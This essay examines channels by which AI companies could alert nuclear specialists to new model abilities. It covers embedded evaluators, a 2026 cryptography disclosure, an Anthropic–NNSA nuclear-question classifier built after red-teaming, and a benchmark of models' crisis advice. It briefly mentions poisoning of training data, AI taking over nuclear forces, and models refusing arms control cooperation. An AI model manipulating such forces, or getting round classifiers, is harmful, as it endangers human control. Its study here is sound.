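The federation suggests "trusted mechanisms" to link the government with AI developers, military operators, the national laboratories and outside experts. It mentions technical briefings, incident reports, recurring dialogues and joint red-teaming, in which specialists from both fields attack a system to find its weak points. Nuclear planners would learn from briefings what models can do in general, while an incident report would cover one event. Red-teaming produces new evidence, and dialogues mostly ensure that people know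 whom to contact. The federation offers these ideas for discussion, without claiming that any participant endorsed them, and does not say which office would be responsible for each mechanism.

Suppose an AI company is testing an unreleased model on commercial satellite images because it hopes to sell the model to insurers and farmers. An evaluator notices that the model detects trucks under camouflage nets far more often than its predecessor did.

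### Noticing a new ability

The evaluator first has to realise there is something to report. The company can then pass on a record of the test: the task, the images given to the model, how often the model was right, and how much help it had.

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, which may be too late to warn nuclear specialists. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while a company is already using the model internally. It cites an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which began long before a final test could have caught it. Apollo Research is not neutral, since it hopes to place its own evaluators inside AI companies, but the timing matters for nuclear warning whoever does the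 testing. If a company uses a model internally for four months before outsiders see it, nuclear planners lose four months of warning.

There may also be no obvious moment for laboratories to warn nuclear specialists, as Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in a preparatory paper for the Federation of American Scientists. The bombing of Hiroshima and the American statement that followed revealed to the world that atomic weapons existed. AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment", because models may improve a little at a time while companies and armed forces gradually adopt them, as happened with electricity and aviation.

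Panda adds that experts can disagree even about a sudden event. Between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, American intelligence assessments differed widely on when the Soviet Union would get them. After the first Soviet test in August 1949, special American aircraft detected radioactive material in the atmosphere, but analysts still disagreed about whether it came from a weapon or a man-made accident. Well after 1949, President Truman still seems to have doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb.

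An AI evaluator has weaker evidence than someone who detects radioactive particles. The particles come from a single event, whereas a model's score at finding hidden trucks might rise gradually from 60 to 75 per cent over three versions. One solution is to agree on thresholds in advance, so that a company reports any model that finds more than a certain share of the trucks in a standard set of images. But thresholds can only cover dangers that people have thought of, so evaluators would also need permission to report a result merely because it looked odd.

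### Deciding whether it matters to nuclear forces

Someone must then judge whether better truck-spotting is relevant to missiles. The company's security staff could make a rough guess, but an official who knows both AI and nuclear weapons should make the judgement. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that when AI companies had worrying results in cryptography in 2026, they took them to the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests models. The center would be a plausible first recipient for a nuclear report too, although it would need nuclear specialists to consult.

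The report should be short and specific. Roundtable participants complained that debate becomes unproductive when people treat "AI" as one thing. They recommended asking which system is meant, which nuclear function it would affect, what control humans keep and what tests are possible. They had in mind AI that a government uses in its own nuclear forces, but the questions also apply to outside threats. In the example, the company would name the model, say that it might expose mobile launchers, explain how much help it needed from an image analyst, and suggest a way to test the claim.

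When a laboratory reports an advance, the most likely failure is that the nuclear specialist does not see why it matters. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the White House's senior director for arms control, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he cannot keep up with a colleague from the technology side in a conversation about what AI can do in nuclear policy. He thinks the same is true of many people in the nuclear field who now work on AI. He also recalls that nuclear specialists generally wondered why they should take on AI when they already had delayed weapons programmes and two rival powers to worry about.

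Chris McGuire worked on Russian nuclear arms control at the State Department before moving to computer chips. In 2021 he suggested that the United States declare it would not use AI for nuclear decisions. Defense Department officials found the idea weird, and McGuire thinks it got into the 2022 review of nuclear policy almost because they had "bigger fish to fry". Attitudes have changed a great deal since then, but an AI laboratory's report about farm images could still easily go unread by a nuclear specialist working on submarine budgets.

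A screener can also forward too much. Suppose the companies send 200 results a year, two of which matter to nuclear forces. A screener who recognises 90 per cent of the important results and wrongly forwards 5 per cent of the others will pass on about 12 a year, fewer than two of them important. If the screener is more cautious and wrongly forwards 20 per cent, the specialists will receive about 41 and may well start to treat the reports as routine.

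### Testing the ability against real systems

Only people with security clearances can determine whether the model that found farm trucks can also find missile launchers, because they have the launchers' real signatures and know what camouflage armies use. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, is a natural candidate to do this. In the other preparatory paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology notes that the agency already uses machine learning for much of the initial processing. The national laboratories could test claims about warheads, and military operators could help test claims about command networks.

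These specialists need a copy of the model or access to it. The company could deliver a copy to a government computer with no outside connection. The specialists could then use secret data, but the company's engineers, who know how to get the best performance from the model, might not have clearance to enter the room. Alternatively, the specialists could use the model on the company's computers, with invented data instead. The engineers could then help, but the results would be less informative about real launchers. The federation concluded that the government may need new arrangements for secure collaboration between operators, evaluators, developers and national laboratories.

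A poor test can overstate or understate what a model can do. Roundtable participants called models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks, unexpectedly bad at others, and sensitive to context. A model that can detect objects hidden under nets in Kansas may fail to do so in a Siberian forest. It may also do much better when an experienced analyst uses it, so participants wanted evaluators to test the people and the model together. They also wanted tests to be repeated, because a reassuring result may hold only until the company trains its next model.

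Some claims are much easier to check than others, as *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains for cryptography. If an attack recovers a secret key within a few hours, the discoverer can share the code for anyone to run. If an attack only speeds up a calculation that is still impossibly long, nobody can run it to the end. A computer-checked proof helps, but human experts often still have to make sure that it proves the right statement.

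Nuclear claims probably also vary in how easily they can be tested. An army can check the claim that a model detects trucks under camouflage nets by hiding some of its own trucks and seeing whether the model finds them. Checking a claim that a model narrows the search for a submarine by a tenth would take many trials at sea, and even the navy that owns the submarine might not be able to reproduce a rival's sensors. Testers can try a cyberattack on a replica of a nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, but would not want to try it on the live system.

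### Choosing a response

The testers give senior officials a finding and ideally say how sure they are of it and how long a repair would take. The officials might come from the Pentagon, the command that operates the nuclear forces, or the White House, whose AI task force adopted its charter in October 2026 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The officials can order a repair, change how the forces operate, or share information with a rival.

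The obvious response to a flaw in NC3 software is to repair it. In the meantime, officials might move messages to a backup link, taking care that the change does not look like preparation for war. The truck example presents a harder choice. The United States carries no nuclear missiles on trucks because, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, American voters would not accept them on the highways. With little of their own to fix, American officials would have to choose between warning Moscow and Beijing and keeping the advantage. It would be wise to decide who may use such reports before the first one arrives.

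The whole process, from report to decision, also has to be quick enough. If the evaluator takes two weeks to write the report, screening takes a month, secure testing takes three months and the decision takes another month, the process takes five and a half months. A rival who started at the same time and needed six months to turn the same software into a military capability would be two weeks from finishing.

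### What each side has to keep secret

An AI company can report to nuclear specialists without learning much from them. Vaddi calls how armed forces are integrating AI "obviously a well-kept secret". US law is even stricter about the design of nuclear weapons. On the usual reading of the Atomic Energy Act, design information is secret from the moment it exists unless the government declassifies it, so a model's answer might be secret before any official has seen it. Anthropic has worked with the US nuclear weapons agency on such questions, but most evaluators could not discuss them with anyone in government.

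The worst effect may be a lack of feedback. If the specialists find that the model can expose launchers, they may not be able to tell the evaluator, who then will not know whether to look for similar results. An evaluator who hears nothing back after ten reports will probably put less work into the next one.

AI companies also keep secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A nuclear specialist may need those details to judge whether and how soon a Chinese company could reproduce a result.

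Each additional reader also increases the risk of a leak. Suppose each person who knows about a weakness has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 10 per cent with ten readers and 63 per cent with 100. Officials limit access to such reports because of this risk, so the people who need a report may never see it. A central file of everything that AI can do to nuclear forces would also be an excellent target for spies.

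Even perfect secrecy would work only for a time. Panda recalls that the Manhattan Project scientists knew before they tested the first bomb that guarding a single "secret" would not stop other countries from building one, because the physics was becoming common knowledge. Panda finds AI only partly similar. A company can guard a particular model or a list of results, but it cannot stop other companies from training a model with the same ability. Keeping a weakness secret therefore makes sense while somebody is repairing it, but much less sense as a substitute for repairing it.

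### Reasons to exaggerate or stay silent

AI companies have an interest in how dangerous their models seem. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies trying to convince investors that business was growing fast while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and said it would at first limit the strongest abilities to trusted testers. The disclosure was responsible, but it also advertised the model's abilities to potential customers. An official who received a similar message about missile launchers would have trouble separating the warning from the marketing.

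A company may also lose by reporting. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, in something like "a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If this is true, an honest report could cost a company months of sales. The company could avoid that loss by not running the test, and nobody outside the company would notice.

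No law specific to nuclear forces appears to require AI laboratories to report advances to nuclear specialists. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

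Laboratories' willingness to report advances depends on trust as well as profit. Early in 2026 Anthropic and the Defense Department fell out over the safeguards on the company's models, and the Federation of American Scientists calls the episode a lesson for everyone who works on AI and nuclear weapons. Engineers who object to some military uses of their model may hesitate to tell the department that the model can find missile launchers. A promise to share reports only with people who protect forces might reassure them, but it would be hard to enforce because the president and senior commanders are responsible for both protection and targeting.

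### Cleared staff and summaries without detail

One remedy is to give a few company employees security clearances. Nuclear specialists could then tell them what to look for, and they could run the right tests without telling everyone else why. This would also solve much of the feedback problem. But vetting takes time, and because the United States normally grants clearances only to its own citizens, many of a company's best researchers would not qualify. The cleared employees would also have to keep things from their managers, who decide which tests to pay for.

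Panda thinks AI could borrow from the Personnel Reliability Program, which vets Americans who work with nuclear weapons. The programme has had lapses, but Panda considers its principle sound for people who operate AI in sensitive places. Panda also points to many public reports, which did not exist when the programme began, of people whose behaviour changed after long contact with AI systems.

Another remedy is to circulate conclusions without the method. Commanders could learn that a certain type of camouflage net no longer hides a vehicle without learning which model was used to discover this, or how. Many more people could read such a summary, and a thief would gain less from it. However, its readers cannot judge the evidence, so they have to trust the sender. This is easier when the recommended action is cheap, so an army will change its nets based on a two-sentence summary, but a navy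 will want to see the data before it redesigns a submarine.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026, some outside evaluators have worked in AI companies' offices. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The team's six members have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, on terms somewhat different from Anthropic's.

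| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff; other organisations have less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they may see | Much of what an employee sees, including internal tools | What falls within the scope agreed with each organisation |
| What they may publish | METR publishes its risk assessments; others have more limited rights | Their own findings |
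| What the company may do | Require narrow redactions, but not veto METR's reports | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), an evaluator with such access can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and use it, talk directly to employees, and report incidents. That evaluator would be well placed to see the truck result months before release. The company also says that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report. A government that wanted evaluators to pass on nuclear concerns could ask for this before the rules are settled.

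SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These are serious objections to METR as a regulator, but they matter less for a warning channel, where an evaluator only needs to notice something and tell the right official, not overrule the company. The company's power to end an evaluator's access could still discourage the evaluator from giving an unwelcome warning.

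A bigger obstacle is that evaluators work for the public. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that they may publish their conclusions without a veto, which is much of their value. Anthropic or OpenAI would redact a finding about missile launchers. If METR's staff obtained security clearances and sent secret reports to the Pentagon, readers of their public reports could no longer assume that METR had told them everything it was free to disclose. It might be better to have a separate person with a security clearance for nuclear matters, whom the evaluators could alert without knowing what happens next.

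Access does not give evaluators nuclear knowledge either. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. METR's specialists know how models misbehave, but they might connect the truck result only with insurance and miss its nuclear relevance.

### The cryptography disclosure of autumn 2026

AI companies have already sent the government one warning of roughly this kind, about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Nuclear forces depend on cryptography as much as banks do. Long mentions that managing these forces includes routinely updating cryptographic keys.

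The first step seems to have worked. In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had "promptly" told the government. VandeHei dates the private conversations to the summer and adds that Google also reported progress, though to a lesser extent. Anthropic had openly published other results in July, and its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes those attacks in some detail and notes that they did not affect any system in use. This time the companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Without the dates, outsiders cannot check how prompt the reports were.

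Translation was hardly a problem, because the NSA employs many of the world's best codebreakers. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models for such dangers and handle an unexpected crisis in encryption. Nuclear specialists have no equivalent agency. The people who know how submarines hide work for the navy, and few of them know much about frontier AI.

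Accounts conflict over what the government did next. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *New York Times* story that the NSA asked both companies to stop, and to confine further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied, and adds that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA disputed such reports on 8 December.

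In their statement of 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause. They defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But they promised more safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks.

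A pause would have left fewer dangerous results for a spy to steal, but defenders would also have known less about how much time they had. Two companies found weaknesses independently within a few months, so a third presumably could too. That supports the companies' position as long as their security is good enough to keep the findings from leaking, which the public has no way to judge.

The government went public on 2 December, sooner than the companies had expected. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive classified and military networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. The same day, it and two other offices said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not tell whether these notices referred to a different result, which Anthropic had published two days earlier after showing it to the government and a group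 of outside cryptographers.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the threat was, while rumours spread and cryptocurrencies fell sharply. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, as saying that the company had received a briefing, that the matter was urgent, and that the details would have to wait. With only a summary, people knew what to do but, as expected, could not tell how worried to be. After a similar leak about missile submarines, foreign governments would also have to guess how serious the threat was.

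Cryptography also had the advantage that standards for the newer encryption already existed. In June President Trump had given federal agencies until 2035 to adopt them, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems, so the warning only had to speed up their adoption. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

It is not clear whether anyone told the nuclear forces in particular. VandeHei, Matishak and Martin, and Caputo and colleagues do not list any nuclear command or weapons laboratory among the recipients. The NSA's advice covers the category of networks that includes NC3, and the agency may well have spoken to NC3's operators privately. According to Matishak and Martin, the encryption methods that the NSA wants removed were never approved for those networks, so NC3 should not have been using them.

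Russia and China could read the NSA's advice as soon as American companies could, and they can upgrade their own systems in the same way. The United States accepted this because its own networks needed the repair. It would not have that reason to publish a flaw in Russian or Chinese camouflage.

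## What the two groups have done together so far

AI and nuclear specialists' most practical joint product is a filter built to detect people asking a chatbot how to build a nuclear weapon. The rest of their joint work has mostly been meetings, usually about whether armed forces should put AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Winter-Levy and Lalwani's worry that an AI advance might expose a previously safe nuclear force has come up at some of these meetings but has seldom been the main subject.

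### A filter for nuclear questions

In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear warheads. The agency's staff first tried to make Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model reveal sensitive nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). That October, President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run safety tests of AI in classified settings. Anthropic and the NNSA did not disclose the results of their own tests.

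After about a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. The NNSA could not tell Anthropic everything it knew about the signs of a weapons project, and Anthropic could not show the NNSA its users' conversations. Anthropic says these limits on sharing information were harder to solve than the technical problems.

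The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's staff, and added some example prompts. Anthropic built the classifier from the list and used the examples to generate artificial prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then made changes, and the two repeated the process.

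The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged no harmless ones, and 96.2 per cent of its labels were right overall. Since all its errors were missed harmful prompts, the 5.2 per cent of harmful prompts it missed must equal 3.8 per cent of all prompts, which means about 73 per cent of the prompts were harmful. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, which is too few to rule out frequent false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless conversations would have about a one in five chance of flagging none of those 80.

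Even a low rate of false alarms matters, because very few real conversations are harmful. Suppose people have 100,000 conversations with Claude about nuclear matters, and 100 of these are dangerous. A classifier with the same detection rate and a 2 per cent false-alarm rate would catch about 95 of the dangerous ones, but also flag about 2,000 harmless ones.

Anthropic got some false alarms when it ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had brought nuclear weapons back into the news, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled them harmless. The classifier also flagged some of Anthropic's own testers, who were sending Claude dangerous questions without knowing that it was running. Anthropic describes no other successful catch in any detail,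 so outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier has ever stopped a real attempt.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls the project "security theater". Khlaaf argues that a model is limited by its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, there are none for the classifier to protect. This is a good objection to the claim that the classifier protects secrets. But a model might also help a bomb-maker by collecting and explaining public information, and the NNSA is well placed to know which public information matters.

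The partnership behind the classifier connected the two fields, however useful the classifier itself proves to be. A nuclear agency turned secret knowledge into something an AI company could use, and its staff learned about a frontier model by trying to break it. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), published on the day of the announcement, 21 August 2025, adds that Anthropic and the NNSA had been looking for ways to use Claude safely in top secret environments. However, the NNSA's expertise is in warheads and nuclear materials. The partnership does not include the navy, which would need to know if Claude became good at finding submarines.

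Anthropic had hoped to expand its work with the Energy Department, but at the end of February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. The order followed a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* account that the dispute reached a crisis over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack. On 4 March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars the department and its contractors from using Claude in their operations, according to *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Arms Control Today, 2026).

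An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. No result of the review appears to be public. The order did not end all contact, since Anthropic was still talking to the government that summer, when it reported its findings in cryptography. But the order put the nuclear partnership in doubt for reasons that had little to do with how well it worked.

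### Talks about nuclear theft and sabotage

Anthropic said it would share its method with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI developers. In 2025, the forum ran a project on nuclear risk with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation in Austria. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) describes two online meetings between AI companies and nuclear security experts, in July and October, and separate consultations. The forum paid for the series.

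The organisers chose a subject that requires less secrecy. They left out weapon design and the command of nuclear forces, and asked whether AI could help criminals steal nuclear material or sabotage a power station. Participants thought that AI would help most with choosing a target and planning the attack. Licence applications, court cases and environmental studies already contain much information about nuclear sites, and someone could use a model to combine it and even guess what officials had blacked out. Some experts doubted that this was new, since older software could also search large amounts of data quickly.

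The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* concludes that testing the guards, fences and networks at nuclear sites may be more useful than testing the models, because a would-be bomb-maker lacks material more than knowledge. That partly supports Khlaaf's scepticism. The forum also found that AI companies can't easily design realistic tests, because they don't know how the sites protect themselves. It hopes to develop tests that need no secret information, as Anthropic and the NNSA did.

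The choice of subject made these meetings possible but also moved them away from deterrence. Neither organisation mentions a nuclear site or AI company that changed its practice as a result of the meetings.

### Meetings about AI in nuclear command

Other efforts dealt with NC3 directly. The most international was the Normandy P5 Initiative. The P5 are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), which are also the five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers. Two research organisations, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group in Mumbai, ran the initiative from January 2022 to December 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, was one of its main funders.

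Experts from the five countries met in person four times and held several online conferences, and the organisers also consulted the countries' disarmament ambassadors. The discussions started with catastrophic risks in general and gradually narrowed to AI in NC3. The last roundtable, in Geneva on 4–6 December 2024, included political leaders, military officials, AI specialists and academics. The process continued even as relations between the five governments got much worse.

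The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) sets out the results of this work. The framework would keep the launch command physically separate from early warning and from software that advises leaders. Operators who used AI to help detect attacks would also need another source of information to check it against. The five countries would promise not to hack each other's NC3 or poison each other's AI training data. They would add AI terms to their shared glossary of nuclear terms, send senior military officers to a meeting every two years, and set up a way to contact each other quickly if AI in NC3 malfunctioned.

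The framework acknowledges that expecting openness about military algorithms may be "utopian", and that inspectors can't verify an algorithm the way they can verify a missile. It also lists reasons why the five might not agree, including that each government is unclear about how it will use AI in nuclear command.

The five governments do not appear to have adopted the framework. According to the institute, all five had already promised, alone or in small groups, to keep humans responsible for nuclear decisions, so a joint promise should have been the easiest part. But experts who met in Washington about three weeks after the institute published the framework counted only four such promises and said nobody had agreed on what they meant in practice.

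The Federation of American Scientists held that Washington meeting, an unclassified workshop, on 27 February 2025, again with money from the Future of Life Institute. Thirty people spent a day discussing how to define AI and NC3, the riskiest uses, how people behave when they work with machines, and China's approach. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) records their conclusions. The participants knew of no American guidance on which uses of AI in NC3 were acceptable, and of no method for comparing AI with other ways to achieve the same goal. For example, people who want AI in NC3 often say that it would give the president more time to decide. A change in doctrine might do the same with less risk, and faster analysis might instead push leaders to decide faster.

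Participants saw little danger in using AI for maintenance and logistics, and much more in using it for planning, targeting or advice to leaders. They also thought the United States had some time to work out how to use AI safely, because much of its NC3 is too old to run modern AI. The federation recommended written rules for new uses of AI, stronger human control, comparisons with simpler alternatives, talks with other nuclear powers, and better training for operators.

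The workshop also discussed how AI affects second strikes. Some participants thought that China might be expanding its arsenal because it feared for the survival of its forces, and that American AI for analysing images could threaten its mobile missiles. Others pointed out that China could use AI to track those searching for its missiles and to hide the missiles better. This disagreement is similar to the one between Pimpale and Geist, but none of the five recommendations deals with it.

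Congress had already declared, in the defence authorisation act for 2025, that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders, so the workshop did not lead to that provision. The federation's next gathering on the subject, in February 2026, was twice as large, and participants still worried about the lack of a common language.

The Institute for Security and Technology has worked in this area longer than most. Its project page, *AI and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, lists a 2018 initiative with the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, a discussion of NC3 modernisation in January 2019, and later proposals for confidence-building measures, which the State Department supported. In April 2025, the institute held another workshop for policymakers, military people and technologists. According to the institute's *AI and NC3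 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025), the participants concluded that there was no credible way to certify AI for military systems, let alone for NC3. They also wanted war games that would test AI advice under pressure.

In December 2025, the institute announced an executive committee and four working groups, on competition between states, views from around the world, technical trends, and rules. It has funding from Longview Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and wants to advise the Pentagon, the command that operates American nuclear forces, other nuclear-armed governments and AI companies. After eight years of work, the institute still described the most basic questions as open, such as how much AI nuclear forces would use and how anyone would approve it. That is little progress for so many meetings, though this is partly because the technology has changed so much.

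The institute's training programme for mid-career nuclear specialists may prove more useful, because its first 26 members can use what they learn in their own jobs without persuading an official to read a report. It is too new to have much of a record.

The largest gatherings have had the least technical purpose. In Chicago in 2025, Nobel laureates and nuclear experts issued a declaration with specific proposals for keeping humans in control and preserving time to decide in a nuclear crisis. On 16 July 2026, more than 200 laureates, scientists, policymakers and religious leaders met in Rome and adopted the Rome Declaration, which calls for better crisis communications, regular "fail-safe" reviews of whether AI could take over or manipulate nuclear forces, and a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into NC3.

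In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin welcomes the political momentum but says its value depends on what governments and companies do next. A treaty would take years, and states can scrap nuclear warheads but not a general technology they already use everywhere. Gryazin would start with voluntary steps, such as telling other countries about exercises involving autonomous systems.

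### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

At most of these meetings, people discussed AI advice on nuclear weapons with little data on what current models would advise. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and Scale AI, a company that tests frontier models, have since collected some of this data. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* announced the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark on 3 December 2026.

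In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use, but argue that models could still influence the assessments and options those humans see. For the benchmark, two experts with doctorates in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, drawing on academic studies and historical crisis data. They checked each other's work, and a third person reviewed it. AI evaluation specialists then looked for wording that might push a model towards a particular answer, and military officers judged a sample to be valid.

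Seventy-six scenarios are about a crisis or war, and the model has to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat, or nuclear use. The other 75 are split equally among arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and deciding whether to build nuclear weapons.

The researchers varied each scenario by changing the country that the model was advising. In the crisis scenarios, this was always one of the nine nuclear-armed states. They also ran each crisis scenario with and without sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. This produced 9,514 prompts. They gave every prompt to each of eight models five times, shuffling the options each time, and collected 380,560 responses.

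In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of their responses. Both of those models are Chinese. Two of the five options were nuclear, so random answers would have produced a rate of 40 per cent. Nearly all the nuclear choices were threats. Google's Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its responses, and Claude never chose it. But Gemini also chose not to escalate more often than any other model, in 58 per cent of its responses.

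The models also gave different answers when the researchers repeated the same prompt:

| Model | Same answer in all five runs | Mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

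*Share of crisis prompts.*

Across all eight models, the five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. The models were more consistent than this figure suggests, because a model that gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time would give it five times in a row in only about 44 per cent of cases. The last column is more worrying for anyone who wants advice from a model. For about a quarter of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an officer who asked only once might get either.

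The country a model was advising affected its choices more than the added sentences about survival and a large nuclear strike. On average, models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The added sentences raised the share of nuclear choices significantly for only three models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT and GLM.

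A model that is cautious in a crisis may not be cooperative in other situations. Claude was among the least forceful models in the crisis scenarios, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Gemini and GLM refused about 70 per cent of the time. When asked whether to build nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99 per cent of the time.

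The answers on arms control may partly reflect the format, which offered only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate". When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control responses and each time proposed to cooperate on certain conditions, as a human negotiator probably would have.

Jensen and colleagues are careful about what such a test can show. They had no human answers for comparison, so nobody knows whether generals or diplomats would be more consistent than the models. All the prompts were in English. A real adviser would also ask for more information, consult allies or send a private signal, but the test did not offer these options. Armed forces would use a model with their own instructions, documents and tools, which could change its answers. Several of the versions tested had more capable successors by the time of the announcement.

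The two groups cooperated well on the benchmark. The international relations experts knew what a plausible crisis looks like, and the AI specialists knew that a model's answer can depend on the order of the options. They also published the scenarios and responses, so others can repeat the test on newer models. But the benchmark only covers the advice a model might give, so a nuclear planner could not use it to learn whether the same model could find a submarine.

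### The dispute over the right forum

In July 2024, diplomats met in Geneva to prepare for the 2026 review conference of the NPT. They disagreed on many issues, but nearly everyone seemed to want more discussion of AI, and some hoped it would revive cooperation on other subjects. Rand (2024), in *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, warns that it could instead make such cooperation harder.

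Rand worries most that governments link one dispute to another. Russia, for example, has refused arms control talks with the United States because of the war in Ukraine. If AI joined the agenda, a state might refuse to discuss AI in its nuclear command unless its rivals gave up the missiles that forced it to decide so quickly. Talks on both subjects would then stall. Rand also fears that vague talk about how revolutionary AI is would feed an arms race, and that diplomats would discuss AI in closed meetings without anyone who understood the technology.

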